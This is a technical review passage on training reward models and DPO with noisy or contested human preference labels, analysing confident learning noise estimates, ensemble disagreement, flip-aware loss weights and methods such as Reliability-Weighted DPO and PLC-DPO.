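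Some weight on diverging pairs is justified. If four annotators split three to one and the population would do the same, the true preference probability is 0.75 and the formula gives a weight of 0.5. Majority voting also explains part of the result, because it records a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote as the same label, so a model trained on majority votes should predict both confidently. But after training on every label, the MultiPref weights were nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.34. The dissenting labels made the model less confident overall but did not help it distinguish contested pairs from the rest.

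The researchers also measured how often a strongly contested pair has a smaller margin than a pair without a strong split. Guessing would give 50%, and the Bradley–Terry models scored 44% to 49%. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 49% and 40% on MultiPref, so size alone does not solve the problem. Mean–variance reward models, which the researchers trained on the full spread of annotators' answers, reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy at picking the preferred response. A model that predicted the distribution of one-to-five ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The text of a pair therefore gives some indication of whether annotators will disagree, but a developer who filtered on these scores would still make many mistakes.

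Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which annotators agreed. This is a useful check with a different kind of model, but it comes from the same paper and data. Afzali and colleagues' later work can't confirm or contradict the finding, because they never compared the weights with how several people judged the same pair. Most of the evidence still comes from these two test sets, and with only three to five annotator judgments per pair, the true split on any one pair is uncertain.

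### When a noise estimate counts the model's errors

Developers also use one model's confidence to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that 125,334 of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF (38.97%) potentially have noisy labels. The figure comes from Cleanlab, an open-source library that implements confident learning.

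Confident learning compares each label with a classifier's prediction, normally from a classifier that did not train on that example. The threshold for each class is the average probability the classifier gives that class over the examples labelled with it. An example labelled "good" is flagged as a possible error if the classifier's probability of "bad" reaches the threshold for "bad". Nobody rechecks the example, so a flag shows only that the classifier confidently disagrees with the label, and either could be wrong. If the classifier's predictions were unrelated to the labels, the method would estimate that roughly half the labels were wrong, even in a dataset with no errors.

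The format of the samples is also a problem. Pan and colleagues train on single responses, each with its own label, but HH-RLHF contains comparisons. Afzali and colleagues give 34,000 pairs as 20% of the dataset, so the whole must have about 170,000. A count of 321,600 samples is nearly twice that, which suggests that each comparison was split into two samples, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. But a good response can be rejected because the other was better, and a classifier can't detect this from the rejected response alone.

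Confident learning can estimate that many labels are wrong even when all of them are right. Suppose that each response has a quality percentile drawn evenly from 0 to 1, that each comparison pairs two responses at random, and that annotators always choose the better one. A response at percentile $u$ wins with probability $u$, so the best possible classifier that sees only one response predicts $u$. The average predicted probability of winning among winners is two-thirds, which is the threshold for confidently classifying a response as a winner. By symmetry, the threshold for losers is a two-thirds predicted probability of losing. Five in nine winners lie above the 67th percentile and are confidently classified as winners, while one in nine lies below the 33rd and is confidently classified as a loser. One in six of the winners that pass either threshold is therefore misclassified, and the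 same holds for losers, so confident learning would estimate that about 17% of the labels are wrong.

The figures for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 3.58% of samples in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF, all of which contain ratings of individual responses. The two datasets with very high estimates, HH-RLHF and SHP (a collection of Reddit comments, at 47.77%), both consist of comparisons. Annotators of HH-RLHF certainly made mistakes and faced near-ties, so some of the 39% is real noise. But Pan and colleagues do not say which classifier produced the flags or how they converted the comparisons, so nobody can tell how much of it is real.

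The estimate also determines how much data their method leaves out. If Cleanlab estimates 39% noise, the method aims to train on the other 61%. Their experiments left out HH-RLHF and used the three datasets with few flags, deliberately reversing some of the labels (20% in the main comparison). This tests whether the method copes with known errors, but not what happens when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a housing lawyer correctly prefers the shorter of two answers about an eviction notice, but the classifier has learned from everyday conversations that longer answers usually win. The classifier confidently predicts the opposite of her choice, and a developer who trusts the flag discards a correct label.

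## Weights based on disagreement between models

An ensemble of reward models gives each pair an average margin and a measure of how much its members' margins differ, whereas a single model gives only one margin. This disagreement might distinguish the eviction pair from the running-routine pair. Poorly informed models should give different margins for the eviction pair, but they should all give margins near zero for the running-routine pair.

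Write $m_k$ for the margin that model $k$ gives to a pair. The mean margin and the spread are

$$\bar m = \frac1K\sum_k m_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac1K\sum_k (m_k - \bar m)^2}.$$

### Scores, margins and the per-prompt constant

A developer could instead measure the spread of the models' scores for one response, but the spread can be large even when the models agree perfectly. Suppose three models score the chosen response 1, 6 and −4, and the rejected response 0, 5 and −5. The scores for each response range over ten points, but every margin is 1, so the three models make identical predictions.

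Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trace the problem to the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt, since each model can learn a different one. They add a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y_1) + r(x,y_2)$, which pulls the two scores in a pair to opposite sides of zero. If the scores add up to exactly zero, each score's size and its spread across models are half those of the margin. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for ensembles and notes that developers often overlook it. Subtracting one score from the other removes the constant without any penalty, so a pair's weight should use the spread of the margins.

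Reward models can differ by more than a constant. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring layers on about 50,000 pairs and tested them on four sets of prompts from RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from about 3 to 14 (a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 to 3.7). The margins also varied substantially, even though a constant added to both scores in a pair cancels out of the margin.

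The ten models that Banerjee and colleagues describe as independently trained are all layers on top of the same frozen language model, Gemma-2B-it. The layers may have disagreed partly because they had not finished training and still reflected their random starting weights. With the paper's learning rate and number of steps, the optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.02, roughly the usual size of the starting weights in a layer this wide.

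### Ten models trained on the same labels

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, shuffling the data differently for each. For every pair, they calculated the mean and spread of the models' margins, where a margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. A negative mean margin shows that the models, on average, scored the response the annotator rejected higher.

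About 25% of the mean margins were negative, even though the models had trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels may be wrong, but ordinary disagreement between people could produce a similar figure. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, three labels in ten will favour the less popular response without anyone making a mistake. Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement on this dataset, which by the earlier rough calculation would put about a quarter of the labels on the minority side.

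As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, sorted the pairs by mean margin and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the recorded ones for 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in a group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest. A negative mean margin is therefore a good guide to which labels GPT-4 would reverse, but a less certain guide to which ones people would, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, such as favoring longer answers.

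The group near zero gives the most direct evidence on whether a low weight reflects annotator noise or something the reward models have not learned. If many of its pairs resembled the eviction notice, with a clear answer that the reward models had not learned, annotators and GPT-4 would often both have found that answer and agreed on well over half the pairs. They agreed on 54%, which suggests that most of these pairs were near-ties or contested. Some could still have a correct answer that neither GPT-4 nor the crowd workers could identify.

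### What each tenth of the data taught

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by mean margin, divided them into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each part.

| Part of the data | Mean margins | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below 0 | Worse than chance |
| 20% to 40% | Around 0 | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Above 0 | Clearly better than chance |

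Reversing the labels in the lowest two parts and training again improved accuracy. This adds little evidence that the labels were mistakes, because it follows almost automatically from the worse-than-chance accuracy before the reversal. Reversing every label in a subset turns the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ into $-\log\sigma(-m)$, so a model that had learned one set of scores can now learn the same scores with the opposite sign. If it was right 40% of the time before, it should now be right about 60% of the time. Selection would also produce worse-than-chance accuracy in a dataset without errors, since a model trained only on the minority labels from many pairs where annotators split 70–30 would learn to predict the less popular response.

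A margin-based weight gives the least influence to the pairs between 20% and 40%, and training on them alone did not improve the model's performance on the validation set. This supports giving them a low weight on this dataset. But the validation pairs came from the same kind of conversations as the rest of HH-RLHF, so a model that had learned, for example, to count days from the receipt of an eviction notice would score almost no better on them.

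The highest tenth did not produce the best model either. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues think the model was learning superficial patterns. Softening the labels helped. A weight that grows with the mean margin would emphasize these pairs most.

All of these experiments sort the pairs by their mean margin across ten models. This mean may be steadier than one model's margin, but it measures the same thing. The researchers did not test whether the spread of the ten margins identifies pairs that need more data.

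### Margin spread and probability spread

They plotted the spread against the mean. After they sorted the pairs into 20 groups, the average spread was flat in the middle and rose towards both ends. They suggest that models tend to disagree on strong preferences and serious labelling errors, and that very strong preferences may contain simple patterns that lead models to learn unreliable features.

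The loss itself may explain much of the shape. A margin of 8 in favour of the chosen response costs 0.0003 and a margin of 10 costs 0.00005, so training has little reason to prefer one to the other, and two models can easily end up two points apart. A simple calculation shows the same effect. If a model has to estimate a margin from the labels of $n$ similar pairs with preference probability $p$, the standard error is about

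$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 pairs, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.20 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.59 at $p = 0.97$. The spread between models can therefore be largest where the preference is clearest, even if the model has seen the same amount of relevant data everywhere.

Three pairs that Wang and colleagues print show how this affects the weights. The first is the running-routine pair, which has a margin spread of 0.22. In the second, with a spread of 0.75, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the recorded label favours "That's a tough one." over a paragraph of sensible advice. In the third, with a spread of 0.99, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the label favours the response that refuses. A developer who set each weight to $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the spread, would give these pairs weights of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.50, so the address pair would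 count least even though its answer is the most obvious.

But epistemic uncertainty concerns the preference probability, which barely changes when a margin near 9 moves by a whole point. The slope of the logistic function at the mean margin converts one kind of spread to the other:

$$s_p \approx s\,p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\bar m).$$

| Pair | Mean margin | Margin spread | Probability spread, by the formula | Probability spread, if the margins follow a bell curve |
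|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.055 | 0.054 |
| Studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The order reverses, and the running pair becomes the most uncertain of the three. The conversion is approximate because it treats the logistic curve as a straight line across the whole spread. As the last column shows, it is accurate for the running pair and too low by about half for the address pair. This error does not affect the ranking.

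The formula can fail badly when the models are split. In the earlier example where half the models predict 0.05 for the eviction pair and half predict 0.95, the margins are about −2.94 and 2.94. Their mean is 0 and their spread is 2.94, so the formula gives 0.74 for the spread of the probabilities. The true value is 0.45, and the spread of a set of probabilities can never exceed 0.5. A developer who has the individual margins can avoid the problem by converting each one to a probability before measuring the spread.

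"Most uncertain" is also relative. A spread of 0.055 means that most of the ten models gave the running pair a probability between about 0.45 and 0.55, so they agree that it is a near-tie. Under the entropy split, this spread accounts for less than 1% of the total uncertainty. If the models had disagreed about the eviction notice as strongly as in the example, the spread would have been eight times as large, but the mean margin would still have been close to zero.

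### Does disagreement track error?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used the TL;DR summaries to test whether real ensembles disagree most where they have learned least. They started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one and trained the whole network. They also gave each member a different half of the data by randomly setting each pair's weight to 2 or 0. This is a form of bootstrapping, which shows how much a prediction depends on the particular labels in the dataset. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

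Such a measure is hard to judge with human labels, because nobody knows the true preference probability of each pair. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and used it as an oracle labeller. They treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, drew artificial labels from them and trained the ensemble on a subset of those labels. They could then compare the ensemble's prediction for each pair with the oracle's probability and separate the ensemble's error from the randomness in the labels.

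The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement on a pair and its error was 0.25 with three members. It rose with ensemble size but reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. By the paper's calculation, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error, so the members often agreed on a wrong prediction and often disagreed on pairs where their average prediction was good.

A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not reach 1, because it gives only the likely size of the error on a pair, and the actual error may happen to be small. If the errors follow a bell curve, and about two-thirds of pairs have an uncertainty within a factor of 1.65 of the typical value, the highest possible correlation is about 0.4. Gleave and Irving do not report how much the true uncertainty varies, so it is hard to say how far their ensembles fell short of the highest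 possible correlation. The oracle is also a reward model, so the experiment would not detect any error that the oracle shared with the ensemble.

Their other experiment tested whether disagreement is useful in practice. An algorithm chose one pair to label from each random batch of 16, until it had 4,096 labels. One version chose the pair with the most disagreement, and another chose the pair on which a model was least confident. A third picked an ensemble member at random and chose the pair that this member scored highest. None did significantly better than choosing at random. The same approach had worked in many simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, so Gleave and Irving mainly attribute the result to poor uncertainty estimates. They add that the summaries may all have been about equally informative, in which case no selection method could have helped much.

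### Noise raises disagreement

Label noise can increase the spread without any change in how much data the models have seen. Consider again a preference probability that each model has to estimate from the labels of 100 similar pairs. If every member trains on a random half of them, as in the TL;DR experiment, the probability spread is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}.$$

This gives a disagreement of 0.05 for a near-tie and 0.017 for a preference that 97% of people share. With only about 12 labels of the second kind, the models would also disagree by 0.05. A developer who sees a disagreement of 0.05 therefore cannot tell whether the models were trained on many labels that point both ways or a few that nearly all agree.

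Mistakes have a similar effect. If annotators record the wrong response 20% of the time, the share of labels favouring the popular response falls from 97% to about 78%, and the spread rises from 0.017 to 0.041. This disagreement is still epistemic, because more labels would reduce it, but more careful annotation would have reduced it too.

All ten models in Wang and colleagues' ensemble were trained on every label, so if 60 of 100 near-ties happened to favour the more formal response, all ten would tend to learn a preference for formality. Their predictions would agree, and the spread would not show how much those predictions depended on chance. Bootstrapping would show this, but on TL;DR it raised the correlation with error only slightly, within the margin of error.

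### Shared pretraining lowers disagreement

Gleave and Irving suspect that their models were too alike because they came from one pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which controlled the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 for each task and model size.

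The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on validation pairs that resembled the training data. On TL;DR, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than one percentage point at every model size. The models differed more when used to pick the best of several new responses. The responses a model picked got higher scores from reward models built on the same pretrained copy than from those built on other copies. When two models from different copies each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

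An ensemble built from one pretrained copy understates how much the answer depends on pretraining, and most ensembles that developers use are built this way. Using several pretrained copies is expensive but improves results. With the largest reward models on TL;DR, the summary with the highest average score beat the starting model's 90.0% of the time when the five reward models came from different copies, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% with a single reward model. A still larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the other reward models' errors.

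Different pretraining does not remove errors that all the models learn from the labels. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to earn high scores from an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half its responses used a list format, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Individual members of the ensemble also encouraged lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models far from their training data can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models then disagree little, so a weight based on their disagreement would treat the prediction as reliable.

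### Which design choices matter

An ensemble of separately trained models is costly, so developers often use something cheaper. *RewardUQ* compares four methods:

- twenty small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model
- eight sets of low-rank adapters, small additions that adjust every layer of the model
- one model trained with DPO that makes twenty predictions, each with a different random part of its last hidden layer switched off
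- a Bayesian linear layer on a frozen model, which calculates its uncertainty directly from the training data

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench. They called a prediction confident if the score intervals of the two responses did not overlap, and ranked the methods by a metric that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

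The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the model. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so any disappointing results may be due as much to that choice as to how the studies measured uncertainty.

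The ranking does not show which method best separates ignorance from noise. Two intervals overlap whenever the margin is small compared with the spread. With the multiplier of 2 that *RewardUQ* uses for ensembles, and scores centred on zero, the running pair counts as unconfident because its margin of 0.0027 is far below twice its spread, 0.44. The pair counts as unconfident even though all ten models score it as a near-tie. The study also checks whether the bounds on the preference probability are reliable, and most methods pass easily. But the check penalises bounds only when they exclude the observed frequency, so a model that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would get a perfect result.

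The Bayesian layer differs from the ensembles in one useful respect. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* tests, its uncertainty depends on which responses people compared and not on which one they chose. If $z$ is the list of features that the frozen model gives a response, each training pair contributes the matrix

$$(z_1 - z_2)(z_1 - z_2)^\top,$$

which stays the same when the label is reversed. A hundred comparisons along one direction in feature space reduce the uncertainty by the same amount whether people split evenly or all agreed, so label noise cannot raise it directly. It measures how well the training data cover a comparison, which is close to what a developer wants to know about the eviction pair. But the frozen model decides what counts as similar. If its features barely distinguish the date on a notice from the date the tenant received it, the two responses look almost identical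 to the scoring layer, and both the margin and its uncertainty will be close to zero.

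## What weight label noise calls for

A low weight reduces a pair's influence but does not correct a wrong label. In the earlier example, mistakes in 20% of the labels reduced the share favouring the popular response from 97% to about 78%. A reward model trained on enough of these labels will predict about 78%. Whether weighting can bring the prediction back to 97% depends on the weights given to each of the two possible labels.

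### Equal and unequal weights

Let $q$ be the share of recorded labels that favour the first response. Give those labels the weight $w_1$ and the opposite labels the weight $w_2$. If the model can choose the margin for this kind of pair freely, without disturbing its other predictions, training minimises

$$-q\,w_1\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\,w_2\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

The derivative is zero when $q\,w_1(1-\sigma(m)) = (1-q)\,w_2\,\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(m)/(1-\sigma(m)) = e^m$, the best margin is

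$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives this result for DPO. If the two weights are equal, the second term vanishes and the optimum doesn't move, however small the weights are. Weights based on ensemble disagreement are equal in this way because disagreement depends on the responses and not on which one the annotator chose, so they cannot turn 78% into 97%.

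Unequal weights can correct the recorded log-odds in the example, 1.28, to the true value of 3.48. The difference of 2.20 is the logarithm of 9, so each label for the popular response has to count nine times as much as a label for the other. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would work, and so would 9 and 1. But a developer needs the true preference rate, 97%, to calculate this ratio, and the training was meant to find that rate. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and use the formula only as a guide to what a learned weight should look like.

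### What equal weights still change

Most preference pairs have a single label. A model that could fit each pair independently would push every margin without limit towards the recorded choice, whatever the weights. In practice, a reward model has to treat similar pairs alike, so giving them equal weights affects how it compromises between their labels.

Suppose a small model must assign the same margin to every comparison between a longer and a shorter answer. The longer answer is preferred in 80% of labels for everyday conversations and 30% of labels for legal questions, and the dataset contains equal numbers of both. Without weights, the model predicts that the longer answer will be preferred 55% of the time. If the legal pairs get a weight of 0.2 because the model's predictions for them are uncertain, that figure rises to 72%, which is further from the 30% that the lawyers chose.

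Weights also change how much the result depends on chance. Suppose each margin is an unknown number $\theta$ multiplied by a known feature $z_i$ of the pair, and $p_i$ is the true preference probability. In a large sample, weighted training estimates $\theta$ with a variance of about

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2 I_i}{\big(\sum_i w_i I_i\big)^2}, \qquad I_i = z_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the variance is smallest when all pairs, including near-ties, have equal weight. If every pair has the same $I_i$ and half of them get a weight of 0.2, the variance rises by 44%, as much as if the developer had discarded 31% of the data.

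### Noise that the loss already allows for

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines two kinds of noisy dataset. In the uncertain kind, the annotator picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true score difference and $\omega$ sets how erratic the choices are. In the mislabelled kind, a separate error reverses each label with a fixed probability.

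With $\omega = 1$, the uncertain dataset follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Annotators will sometimes choose the less popular response, and the ordinary loss already accounts for this. With $\omega = 2$, the reward model learns margins half as large but ranks all the responses in the same order. A per-pair weight has nothing to correct in either case.

Flips change the probabilities in a way that no rescaling can undo. If the flip rate is $e$, the recorded share is

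$$q = (1-e)\,p^* + e\,(1-p^*) = (1-2e)\,p^* + e.$$

When labels flip at rate $e = 0.2$, the recorded preference always lies between 20% and 80%. A 60% preference is recorded as 56%, which reduces its log-odds margin by about 40%, while a 97% preference loses more than 60% of its margin. Flips also stop the log-odds from adding up the way score differences do. Suppose response A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, so that A leads C by 4. After flips, the recorded log-odds are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No three scores can reproduce these values, because the first two would require the third to be 1.98.

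The ranking is often still correct, though. If fewer than half the labels are flipped and flips are equally likely in both directions, most recorded labels still favour the right response. Im and Li prove a bound for a simplified setting with one-word responses, two clusters of prompts and a limited number of training steps. If the clusters are well separated and there are enough pairs, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero until the flip rate nears one half. They obtain nearly the same bound for uncertain labels by converting $\omega$ into an equivalent flip rate. So a developer who needs only the order of two responses may not need to correct for either kind of noise, but one who uses the size of the margin has to correct for flips.

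Label errors that favour one side are more dangerous than errors that are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short, accurate answer and 40% prefer a padded one. If 40% of the first group and 5% of the second record the wrong choice by mistake, the short answer gets only 38% of the labels. More labels would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking, and a correction that assumes the same flip rate in both directions would not reverse that ranking.

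### The weight for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known and symmetric, the developer can put it into the likelihood. Let $p$ be the model's probability for the recorded label. The probability of recording that label, allowing for flips, is $(1-2e)p + e$, and the loss is

$$-\log\big((1-2e)\,p + e\big).$$

The derivative of $p$ with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, so this loss pulls the margin towards the recorded choice with a strength of

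$$\frac{(1-2e)\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-2e)\,p + e}.$$

The ordinary loss pulls with a strength of $1-p$. Dividing one by the other gives the weight that the flip-aware likelihood applies to the pair:

$$w = \frac{(1-2e)\,p}{(1-2e)\,p + e}.$$

We can treat a flip rate of 20% as replacing 40% of the labels with coin tosses, half of which come out right. The weight in the formula is then the probability that the label is a real choice rather than a toss, provided that the model's $p$ is correct.

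The table uses $e = 0.2$. For comparison, it also shows what the earlier confidence weight, $|2p-1|$, would be if a developer applied it to human labels.

| Model's probability for the recorded label | Confidence weight | Flip-aware weight | Ordinary pull | Flip-aware pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
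| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The two weights differ most when the model confidently contradicts the label, where the confidence weight is close to 1 and the flip-aware weight is close to 0. They also differ when the model's prediction is 0.5. The confidence weight then removes the pair, while the flip-aware weight stays at 0.60 because such a prediction is no evidence that the annotator made a mistake.

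The flip-aware weight also treats the two labels unequally, as the earlier example required. At $p = 0.97$, it is 0.744 for a label favoring the popular response and 0.083 for a label favoring the other one, a ratio of 9. Training therefore settles at 97% instead of 78%.

Known flip rates also justify giving less weight to labels from a careless group of annotators. For a near-tie, a label with flip rate $e$ carries $(1-2e)^2$ times as much information about the margin as a clean one, or 36% as much at a flip rate of 20% and 4% at 40%.

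### A wrong label or a wrong model

The formula assumes that $p$ is correct. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of only 0.1 to the answer about the eviction notice that every housing lawyer would choose. A lawyer's correct label then gets a weight of 0.23, the same as a mistaken label to which the model correctly gives a probability of 0.1, because the model's probability alone can't distinguish the two cases.

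Training with the flip-aware loss can correct the error, but slowly. Suppose the dataset contains many such pairs and 80% of their labels are right. At $p = 0.1$, the combined pull towards the right answer is 0.70 under the ordinary loss and 0.15 under the flip-aware loss. At $p = 0.001$, the values are 0.80 and 0.002. The correct answer is still the optimum, but a model that starts out confidently wrong may hardly move towards it before training ends.

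A better estimate of the flip rate would help more than a better margin. If the lawyers mislabel only 2% of pairs, their label at $p = 0.1$ should get a weight of 0.83. Relabelling some pairs from each source would show differences in flip rate that a single rate for the whole dataset hides.

### Learning the weights

Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights from the DPO margin and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. In their theory, the network learns from clean labels, and ideal weights recover the predictions that clean data would have given. In practice, they replace the clean labels with a consistency test. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, leave the responses unchanged, and adjust the weights so that the language model keeps the same preference. The test uses only predictions in which one response has a probability of at least 60%.

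On the TL;DR summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for untouched pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic's HH dialogues the gap was smaller, and at 40% it almost disappeared (0.52 and 0.50). The network can therefore pick out some random flips while most labels are right.

GPT-5.1 compared the trained models' responses with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. Models trained with the learned weights won 61.6% of comparisons on TL;DR and 65.1% on HH at a 20% flip rate. The TL;DR result depended heavily on the 60% cutoff. The win rate was 54.6% with a cutoff of 55% and 50.9% with a cutoff of 70%, both below the best competing method's 55.4%.

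They also tried a fixed weight equal to $p$, which won 55.0% on TL;DR at the same flip rate. It weights the two labels unequally, but in the wrong ratio. The combined pull is $(2q-1)\,p(1-p)$, which is zero only if the labels split evenly or the model is already certain. Any majority, even a genuine 60–40 split, therefore drives the model towards certainty.

### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Luo and colleagues put the weight inside the probability, as $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the annotator's label. If every pair has the weight $1-e$, this is the flip-aware likelihood. Their method gives each pair its own weight, so it needs a way to choose each one. Maximising the likelihood would reverse every label with $p < 1/2$, because with one label per pair the likelihood is highest at $w = 1$ when $p > 1/2$ and at $w = 0$ when $p < 1/2$.

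A penalty prevents this. It is zero at $w = 1$ and rises as the weight falls, up to a limit. A pair keeps its full weight unless the model's margin contradicts the label by more than a threshold scaled to the typical spread of margins in the dataset. The likelihood would also be the same if every label were reversed and every $w$ became $1-w$. The method resolves this ambiguity by starting from an ordinary DPO fit and assuming that most labels are right.

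Near-ties keep their full weight under this rule, as they should if their randomness follows the Bradley–Terry model. The eviction pair also keeps its full weight if the model scores its two answers about equally. If the model is confidently wrong, the pair's weight falls. At a weight of one half the pair has no effect, and at 0 it trains the model to prefer the answer the lawyer rejected. In the language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues chose settings that keep every weight above about 0.54, so the method could remove almost all of a pair's effect but never reverse it.

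They also prove a limit on what any method can recover from one label per pair, since a flip on a near-tie looks exactly like an ordinary choice. If a pair is equally likely to be flipped or not and its true margin is known, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is still wrong 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 5% of the time at a margin of 3. Recovering every flip among 20,000 pairs would take margins of about 10.

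### PLC-DPO

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as clean, flipped or tied. After a short warm-up with ordinary DPO, it divides each pair among the three states according to its standardised margin $z$, which is the margin minus a running average, divided by a running standard deviation. A high $z$ favours "clean", a low one favours "flipped", and a value near zero favours "tied". Fixed constants set how sharply the shares change with $z$, and the method does not estimate a flip rate. With the default settings, moving $z$ from 0 to −1 multiplies the odds of "flipped" against "clean" by about 38.

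The clean share of a pair gets the ordinary loss and the flipped share gets the loss for the opposite label. The tied share gets a loss that pulls the two scores together, as a soft label of one half does. This loss suits a near-tie but not the eviction pair. A weight of one half in Reliability-Weighted DPO instead lets other pairs determine the margin.

Subtracting the average can also make near-ties look flipped and ordinary pairs look tied. Suppose the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A true near-tie, with a margin of 0, has a $z$ of −2 and looks flipped, while a pair with a margin of 2 gets the highest score for "tied". An experiment by Cho and colleagues shows signs of this. They added pairs whose responses had identical quality scores and evaluated them with a model trained on the original data. The average share for "flipped" was 0.194 on these pairs and 0.127 on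 the others, while the share for "tied" was only slightly higher, at 0.094 against 0.084. Luo and colleagues rescale their margins but do not subtract the average, so a negative value still means that the model disagrees with the label.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. The reversed loss seems to matter most. In a smaller test, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the flipped state and to 57.6% without the tied state. Reducing the weight of uncertain pairs, with no reversal or tie loss, gave 53.4%.

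### Better models without finding the flips

Luo and colleagues compared both methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with randomly flipped labels. They used a reward model to compare the responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so 50 means equally good. The second row shows results for a correction that uses the true flip rate for the whole dataset.

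| Win rate by share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Known flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The two methods did about equally well, but they corrected different pairs. Flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction at the three flip rates, exactly what a random choice of pairs would give. They received 26%, 43% and 51% of Reliability-Weighted DPO's correction. That method lowered the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others, so most flipped pairs kept their full weight. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. UltraFeedback may contain errors of its own, but these win rates are poor evidence that either method can identify wrong labels.

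Cho and colleagues report better detection. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a flipped pair had a higher "flipped" share than an untouched one 73% of the time. They added up the shares during training, whereas Luo and colleagues recalculated them from the finished model, which may explain some of the difference. When Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs instead, the figure was 29% at a flip rate of 5%, 37% at 10% and 49% at 20%. Guessing would give 50%. They caution that some untouched labels may be wrong too. But at the 5% rate, the known flips had an average "flipped" share of 0.07, compared with 0.28 for everything else, so the method treated the known flips as more reliable than the other labels.

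The method did much better in simulations with clear preferences. When Luo and colleagues flipped only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, it flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the other pairs. The method is less reliable when the errors follow a pattern. If annotators consistently make mistakes on one kind of response, the initial DPO fit can learn the mistaken preference and the method then stays close to it, so the labels that contradict the model would be the correct ones.

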